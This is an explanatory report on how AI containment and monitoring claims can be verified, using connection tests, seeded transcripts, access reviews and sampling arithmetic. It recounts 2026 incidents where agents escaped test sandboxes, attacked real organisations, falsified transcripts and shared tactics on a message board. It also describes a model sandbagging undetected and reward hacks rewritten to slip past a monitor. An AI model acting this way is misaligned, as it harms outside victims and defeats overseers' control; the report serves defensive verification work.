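# Verifying AI containment and monitoring: direct checks, access control reviews and tamper signals

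## What is being verified, and what counts as direct and indirect evidence?

Companies that build advanced AI models confine and monitor them. They run models in isolated computing environments, block their internet access, guard the files a thief would need to copy a model, and have people or other programs read the record of what a model did. Outsiders mostly know about these measures from the companies' own statements. Verification means confirming whether such a statement is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the word this way and distinguishes it from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. Computer scientists also use the word for analysing whether a program behaves as expected, an ambiguity that Mittelsteadt (2021) points out in *AI Verification*.

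A containment measure limits what an AI system can reach or what can leave its environment. A monitoring measure records or reviews what the system does and raises an alarm. Both can fail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the internet in 2026 during tests that should have kept them offline.

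### An agent in a sandbox

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to fix bugs in a large program. The agent is a model that works through a task by issuing commands on a computer. It runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and a firewall rule blocks every connection from the sandbox to the internet. A transcript records each command and its result. A second model, the monitor, reads the transcripts and passes suspicious ones to a staff member. The developer then tells the public that its agents cannot get online and that it monitors everything they do.

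A direct check of that statement tests the measure, takes readings from it or physically inspects it while it operates. For example, a verifier might try to connect from the sandbox to an outside address. Indirect evidence, such as documents, logs, interviews, permissions and seals, lets a verifier infer the state of the measure without testing it. Two forms matter most here. An access control review examines which people, programs and AI agents can change or switch off the measure, and whose approval they need. A tamper signal is a sign that somebody altered something, such as a broken seal, a missing log entry or a changed file fingerprint (a short string computed from a file, which changes if the file does).

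Reading the developer's written network policy gives indirect evidence. Reading the rule on the running firewall is a direct check, but a weak one, because even a correct rule doesn't affect traffic that takes another route. NIST, the US standards institute, divides security assessment methods into examining, interviewing and testing, and only testing tries the measure in operation.

"Containment" has two meanings, and a verifier needs to know which one a developer intends. In the example, it means keeping the agent inside its sandbox. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses "containment measures" to mean information security that stops outsiders from stealing a model, or the model from copying itself out. These measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough hardware can run. The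 two meanings overlap when an agent tries to copy out its own weights, but otherwise one kind of containment can succeed while the other fails. The sandbox in the example may be flawless while fifty engineers can copy the weights from a server. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch, in which a company secures its public product well but leaves its weight storage comparatively exposed, and an audit of the product alone would miss it.

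### Four claims in one sentence

To verify the claim "Our agents cannot get online", a verifier has to establish that the block exists, covers all the activity it should, works, and has kept working since the last check. The same four points have to be established for the monitor.

Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, assessors check something close to this: whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. Coverage, the share of an AI system's activity to which a measure applies, is worth listing separately because a measure can meet all three criteria wherever the developer installed it and be absent elsewhere. Even an accurate report of high coverage can leave out the most important runs. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that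 read its models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents broke out.

The following table applies the three kinds of evidence to the example.

| Claim | Direct check | Access control review | Tamper signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure exists | Find the block on the running firewall; watch a transcript arrive at the monitor | Find out who administers the block and the monitor; if nobody does, doubt that they exist | Little use: a seal or fingerprint needs something to protect |
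| It applies to all the activity it should | Launch agents in every way that staff launch them, and count which ones lack the block or the monitor | List who can start an agent outside the sandbox or exempt a project from monitoring | A gap in the numbering of transcripts; computer time with no transcript to match |
| It works | Attempt a harmless connection to an outside test address; plant a harmless transcript that the monitor should flag | Little use: at best, the agent has no permission to change the block | None: a seal can be intact on a faulty block |
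| It has gone on working | Repeat the tests, preferably without notice | List who could have changed the measure since the last test, and with whose approval | Compare the firewall's fingerprint with the one from the day of the last test |

The harmless planted events in the third row are seeded tests. They have no good indirect substitute, because permissions and seals can show only who could change a control and whether anyone did, not whether the control worked in the first place.

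Indirect evidence is much stronger on the last row. Mittelsteadt's scheme for checking military AI uses both kinds of evidence. Inspectors first examine the relevant code and record its fingerprint, then compare fingerprints on later visits to check that the approved code hasn't changed. He calls the second stage "sustained verification". It can spare inspectors from rereading the code, but its value depends entirely on the first inspection.

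Even the last row has a complication, because most changes to an AI system are legitimate. Brundage and colleagues list some that can alter the system's risk without changing the model, such as enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter's threshold or swapping one safety classifier for another. They call this configuration drift, and warn that it can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. These changes aren't tampering, but a changed fingerprint would still be useful because it shows that the old test result no longer applies to the system now running. However, a developer that updates its systems every day will produce changed fingerprints every day, and somebody has to decide which of them call for a new test.

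### What can make a measure fail

How much a piece of evidence is worth also depends on why the measure failed. The simplest cause is an honest mistake. An engineer who leaves a test machine connected to the internet is hiding nothing, so one attempted connection will expose the error. Indirect evidence can miss it. An access control review finds nothing wrong, because the engineer had permission to configure the machine. If the setting was wrong from the first day, there is no tamper signal either, because nobody altered it. The measure then fails silently, without raising an alarm. Charnock and colleagues attribute both the Anthropic and the Meta incidents to misconfigured test environments, so such mistakes matter in practice.

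An announced test can miss tampering by an insider, because an administrator who lifts the block for a night can restore it before the test. Requiring two people to approve every change is more useful against insiders, as is keeping a log that the administrator cannot edit. The weak point is an account that controls both the firewall and the log, since a single misuse of it can disable both the block and the signal meant to reveal that the block has failed. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure. An access control review is well suited to finding such accounts.

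Outside attackers often look like insiders because they use stolen credentials. Charnock and colleagues note that these are one of the most common ways into an organisation, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. An access control review cannot identify the thief, but it shows how much a single stolen key would open. This matters most for the model weights, because copying a file may leave every seal and setting unchanged.

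The AI agent is an unusual cause of failure because it also produces much of the evidence. The transcript in the example is a record of the agent's own commands, and a capable agent may find a way to falsify it. After the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research found falsified records of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, as Charnock and colleagues report. One direct check of a sandbox is to tell a capable model to escape from it, but a failed escape may mean only that the model did not try. OpenAI found that its model Astra, when prompted to do so, could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. A test carried out by a person or a simple program avoids this problem but tries fewer and cruder attacks. An access control review should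 list AI agents as well as human staff, since developers may give internal agents access to production code, safety tests and even model weights.

The hardest adversary is a state hiding a treaty violation, which may control the building, the staff, the paperwork and perhaps the supply of chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask what would suffice against such a state. They separate the question of whether the declared uses of large computing clusters comply with the rules from the question of whether there are undeclared ones. Even a perfect test of the sandbox in the example helps answer only the first question, and gives no evidence about a second data centre the inspectors don't know about.

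Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence. One layer relies on security features inside AI chips, two on devices outside the chips (taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters), and three on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. They expect that a state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. By contrast, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. How well these would work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring in addition to seals, so that seals are not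 the only defence against tampering.

No combination of these will stop every cheat. Mittelsteadt assumes that an actor with enough will and money can deceive any inspection regime, and borrows from nuclear arms control the more modest standard that inspectors should detect a significant violation in time to respond. A method that falls short of this standard may still deter cheats who cannot be sure of escaping notice.

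### Who does the checking

The developer's own staff can examine containment most closely, since they can test the sandbox at any time and fix it the same day. But they work for the company whose claim is being verified, and few companies have committed to internal audits of their staff's work. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, and seven got zero for the involvement of internal auditors.

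A hired auditor is more independent but sees less. Brundage and colleagues grade such audits on four "AI Assurance Levels" by what the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, the auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system, accepts the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. At level 2, the auditor spends months gathering firsthand evidence and can catch negligence or gaps between written policy and practice, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Level 3 involves years of access to everything and should expose most concealment, provided that nobody has compromised the monitoring infrastructure. Level 4 does not rely on that condition and is meant to withstand a determined, well-funded deceiver. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. The audits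 companies can buy today are therefore much better suited to finding an engineer's careless mistakes in the sandbox than an administrator's deliberate deception.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an embedded evaluator as an independent assessor who works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. METR has six people in this role at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators. An embedded evaluator could try the connection from the sandbox in person, if the company allows it.

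Where a law provides for government inspectors, they do not need an invitation. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two at every nuclear power plant. Nothing equivalent exists for a treaty on AI, whose inspectors would need permission from a state with secrets to protect. Mittelsteadt therefore proposes showing them only the parts of a system that matter to the treaty. For the sandbox, that might mean letting them examine the firewall and the monitor but not the agent's task or the model's design.

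### The price of looking directly

All of these verifiers have reason to want fewer direct checks. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, all with very high uncertainty. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident, they spent six days on site, and running the AI models that helped them read the transcripts cost about $400,000. Tests on live systems can also set off false alarms and interrupt real work. Anyone who tests a sandbox thoroughly learns where it is weak, and developers will not share that knowledge freely. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had yet examined a developer's sandboxes and permissions.

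Indirect evidence also takes work, since lawyers have to read and redact documents before they leave the building. But reviewing a list of permissions or comparing fingerprints is easy to repeat, does not interrupt the agent's work and need not expose the system's contents. If such evidence could support the same conclusions as direct checks, a verifier might test the sandbox once a year instead of once a week, or a treaty inspector might visit the data centre periodically instead of staying there. How much direct checking can indirect evidence replace, for which of the four claims, and against whom?

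## How is containment checked directly, and what do such checks miss?

Checking a sandbox directly means trying to get something out of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest what an outside assessor could test: how easily a capable model can escape, what data can leave the sandbox, whether an agent that takes over a supporting program could reach the internet or other internal networks, and how long an escape would go unnoticed. These targets are concrete enough to turn into a procedure. Assessors could also examine how a developer decides which agents need a sandbox, since practice varies. Anthropic has reported that only some of its internal agents run in one, while OpenAI requires isolation for any job that executes model-written code.

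### Testing a sandbox

To check the firewall around the bug-fixing agent, the tester starts by listing every connection the sandbox permits. Even a well-sealed sandbox usually permits some, because the agent has to contact the model that drives it and may need a package service, an internal store of ready-made software that programs download and build on. The tester should compile the list on the running machine as well as from documents, and should make a separate list for each type of job because the permitted connections can differ. In OpenAI's research environment, for example, some jobs were meant to have no internet access or tools at all, while others had limited browsing or package downloads.

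The tester then tries connections that the policy forbids. These attempts should start inside the sandbox, under the same account and settings as the agent, and go to a harmless outside address that the tester controls. The tester can then check the receiving machine's log to see whether anything got out, since an error message inside the sandbox shows only that no reply came back. The tester should also try a permitted connection, because a sandbox with a broken network would block every forbidden connection too.

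The next step is to compare the intended policy with the rules in force. This requires a written policy that everyone involved has agreed to, because a successful connection is a fault only if somebody meant to block it. Rules that are stricter than intended also cause problems. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent responded by trying to break into the package service.

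Anything the sandbox can contact is part of the containment, since a service with its own internet connection can become a way out. Testers can search such a service for flaws, but it is quicker for the developer to give them control of a test copy and let them see what they can reach from there. This shows how much damage a flaw in the service could do, even if nobody has found one.

Extra layers of protection make a connection test harder to interpret. OpenAI now places high-risk jobs behind two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computing cluster. If a test connection fails, at least one layer works, but the other may have failed unnoticed. To find out, the tester has to disable each layer in turn on an isolated copy and repeat the test.

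Measuring how long a breach would go unnoticed requires staging a harmless one and timing it. The timing should run until somebody cuts the connection, since an alarm doesn't stop a breach unless someone acts on it. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling test traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts it causes. That avoids disruption, but if the people on duty can see the label, the exercise tests the alarm software but not their response.

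Finally, the tester repeats all these checks after each change. OpenAI concluded from its own incident that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because gaps can arise from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. Some of these changes happen outside the developer. Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers, describes an example in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. One of its tests involved a fictional company whose name turned out to match a real web domain. Irregular had looked for such overlaps and missed this one. It now recommends checking before every run, because people register new domains all the time.

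### When the connection was open all along

The simplest containment failure is a sandbox that was never isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests built by Irregular. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden text. The test machines had live internet access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had believed the machines were offline and had told the models so in its prompts.

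In its first assessment, Anthropic rated the Claude Opus 4.7 case the most serious of the three. The model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

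Nobody noticed the three cases when they happened. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified the three cases, the earliest of which dated from April, about three months before. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't detected anything either. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. According to a later Anthropic assessment, this set contained a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January, about seven months earlier.

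The two companies describe the extent of the fault differently. Irregular traces all the public disclosures about its tests to one issue in a single scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of the first three cases. The discrepancy may arise because Irregular concentrates on the scenario with the unlucky company name. If the fault was confined to one scenario, a single connection test there would have exposed it, but if several scenarios had open connections, a tester would have needed to check each scenario to be sure of finding them all.

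Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. A tester who finds an open connection therefore can't assume it is a mistake. Irregular has promised to document each test's setup and agree on it with the customer, which would at least give a tester a record to compare with the running system.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet during a capture-the-flag test because of a misconfiguration and compromised an outside organisation, according to a letter from US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all got online and compromised outside organisations while being tested with Irregular. Irregular objected to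 the description "sandbox escape", reasonably, since the models had encountered no barrier. Its own investigation had shown that the scenario with the real domain name affected several customers.

A supplier's mistake can thus make several developers' claims false at once, and an auditor who examines only the developers' own sandboxes will miss it. Anthropic had been hardening its internal systems since April and using its models to search its sandboxes for weaknesses. But it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, so the sandboxes that failed had received less attention than others.

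### The odds of finding a breach by reading transcripts

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. The chance that a sample contains evidence of a breach is easy to work out. Suppose that *d* out of *N* transcripts record a breach, and that somebody reads *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one of the *d* is

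1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance of missing every breach: the number of possible samples that contain none of the *d* transcripts, divided by the number of all possible samples. When *d* is small, it is very close to (1 − n/N)^d, which is easier to calculate.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs. The three incidents involved six of these runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4.2% chance of including at least one breach, or 2.1% if each incident had involved only one run. A reviewer would have had to read about 15,400 runs for an even chance of finding a breach, and about 55,400 for a 95% chance.

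The real odds are worse, since the formula assumes that readers recognise every breach they read. These tests consist of attempted attacks, so almost every transcript looks suspicious. Irregular found that breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, so a reader who skims only the opening will miss most of them. If readers recognise only half of the breaches they read, the 4.2% chance falls to about 2.1%.

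The formula also assumes a complete list of transcripts. Anthropic's January breach was outside the 141,006 runs, so even reading all of them would not have revealed it. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

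A connection test is much more likely to find the problem because it looks for the cause. Only six of the runs in the first review ended in a break-in, but an open connection can be found whether or not a model ever uses it. There are also far fewer environments to check than transcripts. Suppose a developer has 200 environments, five of which are open to the internet by mistake. Testing 20 at random would find at least one of the five about 41% of the time. But a script can run the tests, so there is little reason to sample, and testing all 200 would find all five. Anthropic says in its July account that checking every internet path before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

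### A flaw that nobody knew about

A connection test would probably have missed the route to the internet that OpenAI's agents found in July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations in sandboxes that it believed could download software only through internal services. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service.

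OpenAI's technical report describes earlier warnings. Agents reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, and around the same time an internal team saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 26 June, agents in an evaluation gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out the service, and the agents were cut off nine days after they had gained control.

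OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Its timeline records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July. A tester running the same check that day might well have reported that the repair worked. About 35 hours later, agents got online through a different flaw in the same service.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own network. The next day, when its agents had been online for 12 days, OpenAI concluded that they were probably responsible for the Hugging Face breach as well.

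A failed connection is therefore evidence about the routes the tester tried, at the time they tried them. It is much weaker evidence about a route that depends on an undiscovered flaw. The other parts of the procedure might have worked better. A list of permitted connections would have included the package service, and giving testers control of a copy of that service would have shown whether someone who took it over could reach the internet. That would have exposed the weakness without anyone needing to discover the particular flaws. OpenAI's designs now also assume that an attacker may control any job, service or machine, and that the remaining layers should still hold.

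OpenAI is also building AI agents to attack its defences regularly. This is probably the best way to search for unknown flaws, because a capable model can try far more routes than a tester with a checklist. But a small test can easily miss a rare flaw. If a flaw lets one run in 1,000 escape, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 100 runs will produce no escapes. In a later evaluation of 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is above 99%.

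The test runs also need to be as demanding as the real ones. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the improvised message board they used to share information. The seven Anthropic runs that led to break-ins each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An hour-long escape attempt is weak evidence of what the same model might do on its second day. A pass also doesn't carry over to a more capable successor, which may find flaws that the earlier model couldn't. Even with enough time and runs, the model may not try to escape, as OpenAI's finding about Astra's deliberate underperformance suggests.

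### Anthropic's rules for evaluation environments

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic published the rules it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt. It says it also follows them internally. It had concluded that its evaluations relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Under the new rules, cybersecurity evaluations run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic wants this configuration checked before every evaluation, which would address the kind of mistake that occurred with Irregular. It does not specify who must carry out the check, which seems risky because the original fault arose from a misunderstanding between developer and supplier.

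Before the evaluation starts, the model under test has to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape. Testers must supervise closely and instruct the model to stop and report if it gets out. The test should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape does no harm. Anthropic asks for lengthy testing because a full evaluation may involve hundreds or thousands of runs. But it sets no minimum length, so two testers could both follow the rule and get evidence of very different strength.

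Testers must also confirm that each task has a solution. This matters for containment because agents that cannot complete a task tend to look for other ways to do it. In the evaluation that preceded the Hugging Face breach, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Removing impossible tasks should reduce attempts to break the sandbox, though it won't make the sandbox stronger.

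Another rule requires testers' prompts to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of asserting that there is no connection. The earlier prompts had stated an unchecked claim about containment as fact. Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to question whether the systems they found were real. In its later assessment, Anthropic put more of the blame on the models, which had disregarded considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

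Anthropic also added a classifier, a program that flags suspicious model actions, to its own systems to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and reviewed transcripts from recent internal evaluations. In the transcripts, it found that models had used several misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox software, but a transcript review has the weaknesses already described and can't establish that the boundary would survive a determined attempt.

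Some evaluations will continue to need the internet, so containment in them depends on monitoring. In an incident reported on 4 August, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection test would have found nothing wrong. For such evaluations of its unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

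## How is monitoring checked directly?

Somebody has to test the whole monitoring pipeline, from the agent's action to the human response, to establish whether testers can detect and halt a run that exceeds its scope. For the bug-fixing agent, this pipeline has five stages. Software records each action in a transcript and sends the transcript to a monitor, which scores how suspicious it is. A filter escalates the most suspicious transcripts to a person, who reads them and decides what to do. Much of this monitoring is offline, meaning it happens after the agent has acted.

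A harmful run goes unnoticed if any stage fails, so the share caught is the product of the stages' success rates. Suppose capture and routing each work for 95% of harmful runs, the monitor flags 80% of those it receives, the filter passes on 90% of the flagged ones, and the reader recognises 90% of what arrives. The whole pipeline then catches about 58% of harmful runs (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), but a developer that tested only the monitor would report 80%.

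Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. GovAI recommends that developers publish the share of planted attacks that reach a person, the share that human reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection.

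### Following a marked run through the pipeline

The simplest way to check that monitoring captures agent activity is to launch a harmless agent run containing a unique phrase, then search the stored transcripts for that phrase. The tester should compare the transcript with a record that the agent cannot edit, such as the machine's own log of commands, because agents have falsified transcripts before. Some test runs should also end abruptly, because this may cause losses that a run that finishes normally would not reveal. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity in the Hugging Face incident was missing from the transcripts, which Charnock and colleagues attribute to environments that reset and runs that ended early.

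Marked runs also won't reveal activity that starts outside the usual routes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading on ai.rud.is of Anthropic's assessment of the dangers its models pose, describes such a case from the assessment. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

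To find such gaps, a verifier has to check records of computer use, which exist whether or not anyone monitors the agent, for model activity with no matching transcript. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Routing matters because having the strongest monitors read everything would be very expensive. ai.rud.is lists the following rates for Anthropic's internal traffic.

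| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | The model's output only | All |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | The prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | The prompt and the output | 0.2% |
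| Everything else | The prompt and the output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

How much a low sampling rate matters depends on whether Anthropic samples whole runs or individual calls to the model. If it samples 0.2% of runs, a harmful run has a 0.2% chance of review. If it samples 0.2% of calls, there is about a 63% chance that the monitor reads at least one call from a 500-call run, although that call may look innocent on its own.

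To test routing, the tester sends marked runs of every type and checks which monitor receives each one. The tester should also check whether an agent can change its own routing, since a monitor is little use against an agent that can opt out. Charnock and colleagues report that in early 2026, a METR researcher with three weeks of live access to Anthropic's monitoring found previously unknown coverage gaps, including a fault that left calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts) unmonitored.

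To test scoring, the tester plants transcripts of harmful behaviour and counts how many the monitor flags. The test should also include ordinary transcripts, because false alarms add work for the later stages. If ten of a million runs are harmful, a monitor that flags 80% of harmful runs and 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 1,008 alarms, of which eight are real. Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 flagged runs a week, so at that rate a filter has to discard most of the alarms while keeping the eight real ones.

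Testers should keep the planted transcripts in the pipeline after the monitor flags them, to see whether they reach a human reviewer. They should also replay the transcripts whenever the filter changes. Anthropic has acknowledged that it occasionally updates its filters without measuring whether this increases the number of harmful runs they miss, and that it has not extensively evaluated its human review.

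Reviewers should know that tests happen but not which transcripts are tests. The tester should measure response time from when the agent acts, so that it includes any time the alarm waits in a queue. The tester should also record what the reviewer decides. In OpenAI's June 2026 alert, capture, scoring and escalation all worked, but the on-call staff let the agent continue scanning the network.

### How many seeded tests are enough?

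If a pipeline misses a fraction *p* of harmful events, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent seeded tests is (1 − p)^n. To turn a clean result into a limit on *p*, the verifier finds the miss rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After *n* tests without a miss, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sixty tests without a miss support a claim of "below 5%", and 300 support "below 1%". The confidence level describes how rarely a bad pipeline would pass. For example, a pipeline that missed 5% of events would get through 60 tests without a miss only about 4.6% of the time.

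One miss in 60 tests raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 5% to nearly 8%. A verifier who allows for one miss needs about 473 tests to support a miss rate below 1%. If the developer repairs the fault and repeats only the failed test, it cannot claim a rate below 1%, because the repaired pipeline has passed only one test, not 300.

Monitors miss too many attacks for the 3/n rule to help much in scoring. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%, and a verifier who saw a monitor catch 80 of 100 planted attacks could estimate its true catch rate at roughly 71% to 87%. The rule is better suited to capture and routing, which should hardly ever fail. It can also check a stated sampling rate. If a developer claims to review 0.2% of a type of traffic, and the monitor picks up none of 1,500 marked items, the claim is probably false.

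All these calculations assume that the tests are random draws from the same population as the events the verifier worries about. But there are few known cases of deliberate sabotage by AI agents to draw from, so testers write their own attacks. If the monitor catches an agent copying secret files in all 300 tests, it probably misses less than 1% of agents that copy secret files in those ways. It could still miss every agent that quietly weakens a safety experiment.

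Small variations on one attack add little evidence. Sixty transcripts based on six ideas may pass or fail in groups of ten. They would then provide only about as much evidence as six tests, and six tests with no misses rule out only miss rates above 39%.

A monitor's measured detection rate can depend heavily on the choice of attack. Anthropic tested one of its training monitors on known reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor reliably detected about 90% of them. Anthropic then had a model repeatedly rewrite the detected hacks, with access to the monitor's reasoning between attempts, and about 40% of those tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial, and an ordinary agent would not see the monitor's reasoning. Even so, a verifier who knew only the 90% figure would badly overestimate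 the monitor's performance against a persistent opponent.

OpenAI used a different benchmark and reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. These were real events, but GovAI notes that the result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A tester could combine the two methods by replaying transcripts of real incidents and having people or models devise subtler versions.

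### Can repeated attempts make up for a weak monitor?

Developers also treat the absence of alarms as evidence. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argued that if earlier models had been consistently pursuing harmful goals, their wide use would probably have produced warning signs. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) summarises a more detailed argument from the August report. According to that argument, a model causing serious harm through internal use would probably make several attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors. Anthropic would probably detect at least one and could then prevent the worst of the harm.

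The arithmetic can support this argument. If a pipeline catches 58% of attempts, as in the earlier example, the chance that three independent attempts all escape is about 7%. But the result depends heavily on where the attempts occur. Where Anthropic reviews only 0.2% of traffic, ten attempts would all escape about 98% of the time if it samples whole runs, even with a perfect monitor.

Attempts by the same model are also unlikely to be independent, because a monitor that misses a trick once will tend to miss it again. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, since it did not notice its models breaking into real organisations until OpenAI's incident prompted a search. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the same company in four separate runs, and Anthropic had missed all of them until then. The objection applies most strongly to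 Anthropic's monitoring before July. Anthropic has since expanded that monitoring, but a verifier would need new seeded tests to know how much difference this has made.

### Eleven months of missing alarms

One seeded test could have exposed another gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons and to log the requests they flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

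The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. Finding the affected requests later required going back to the raw transcripts. The missing flags would have looked the same as good behaviour to anyone reading the log.

However, some people on these platforms were red-teamers, whose job was to try to provoke harmful answers. Their work should have triggered flags regularly, so several months without any would have been suspicious. The red-teamers were in effect running seeded tests, but nobody was checking whether the classifier responded.

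A more deliberate test would use each route to the model to send one request that the classifier should block, then check that it was blocked and logged. The feedback platforms would have failed this test immediately. But 300 successful tests on Anthropic's public products would have missed the problem, because the classifier could work perfectly there. The tester would also have needed a complete list of routes. A list based on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would have omitted the feedback platforms, because Anthropic had not considered them as a source of risk in that report.

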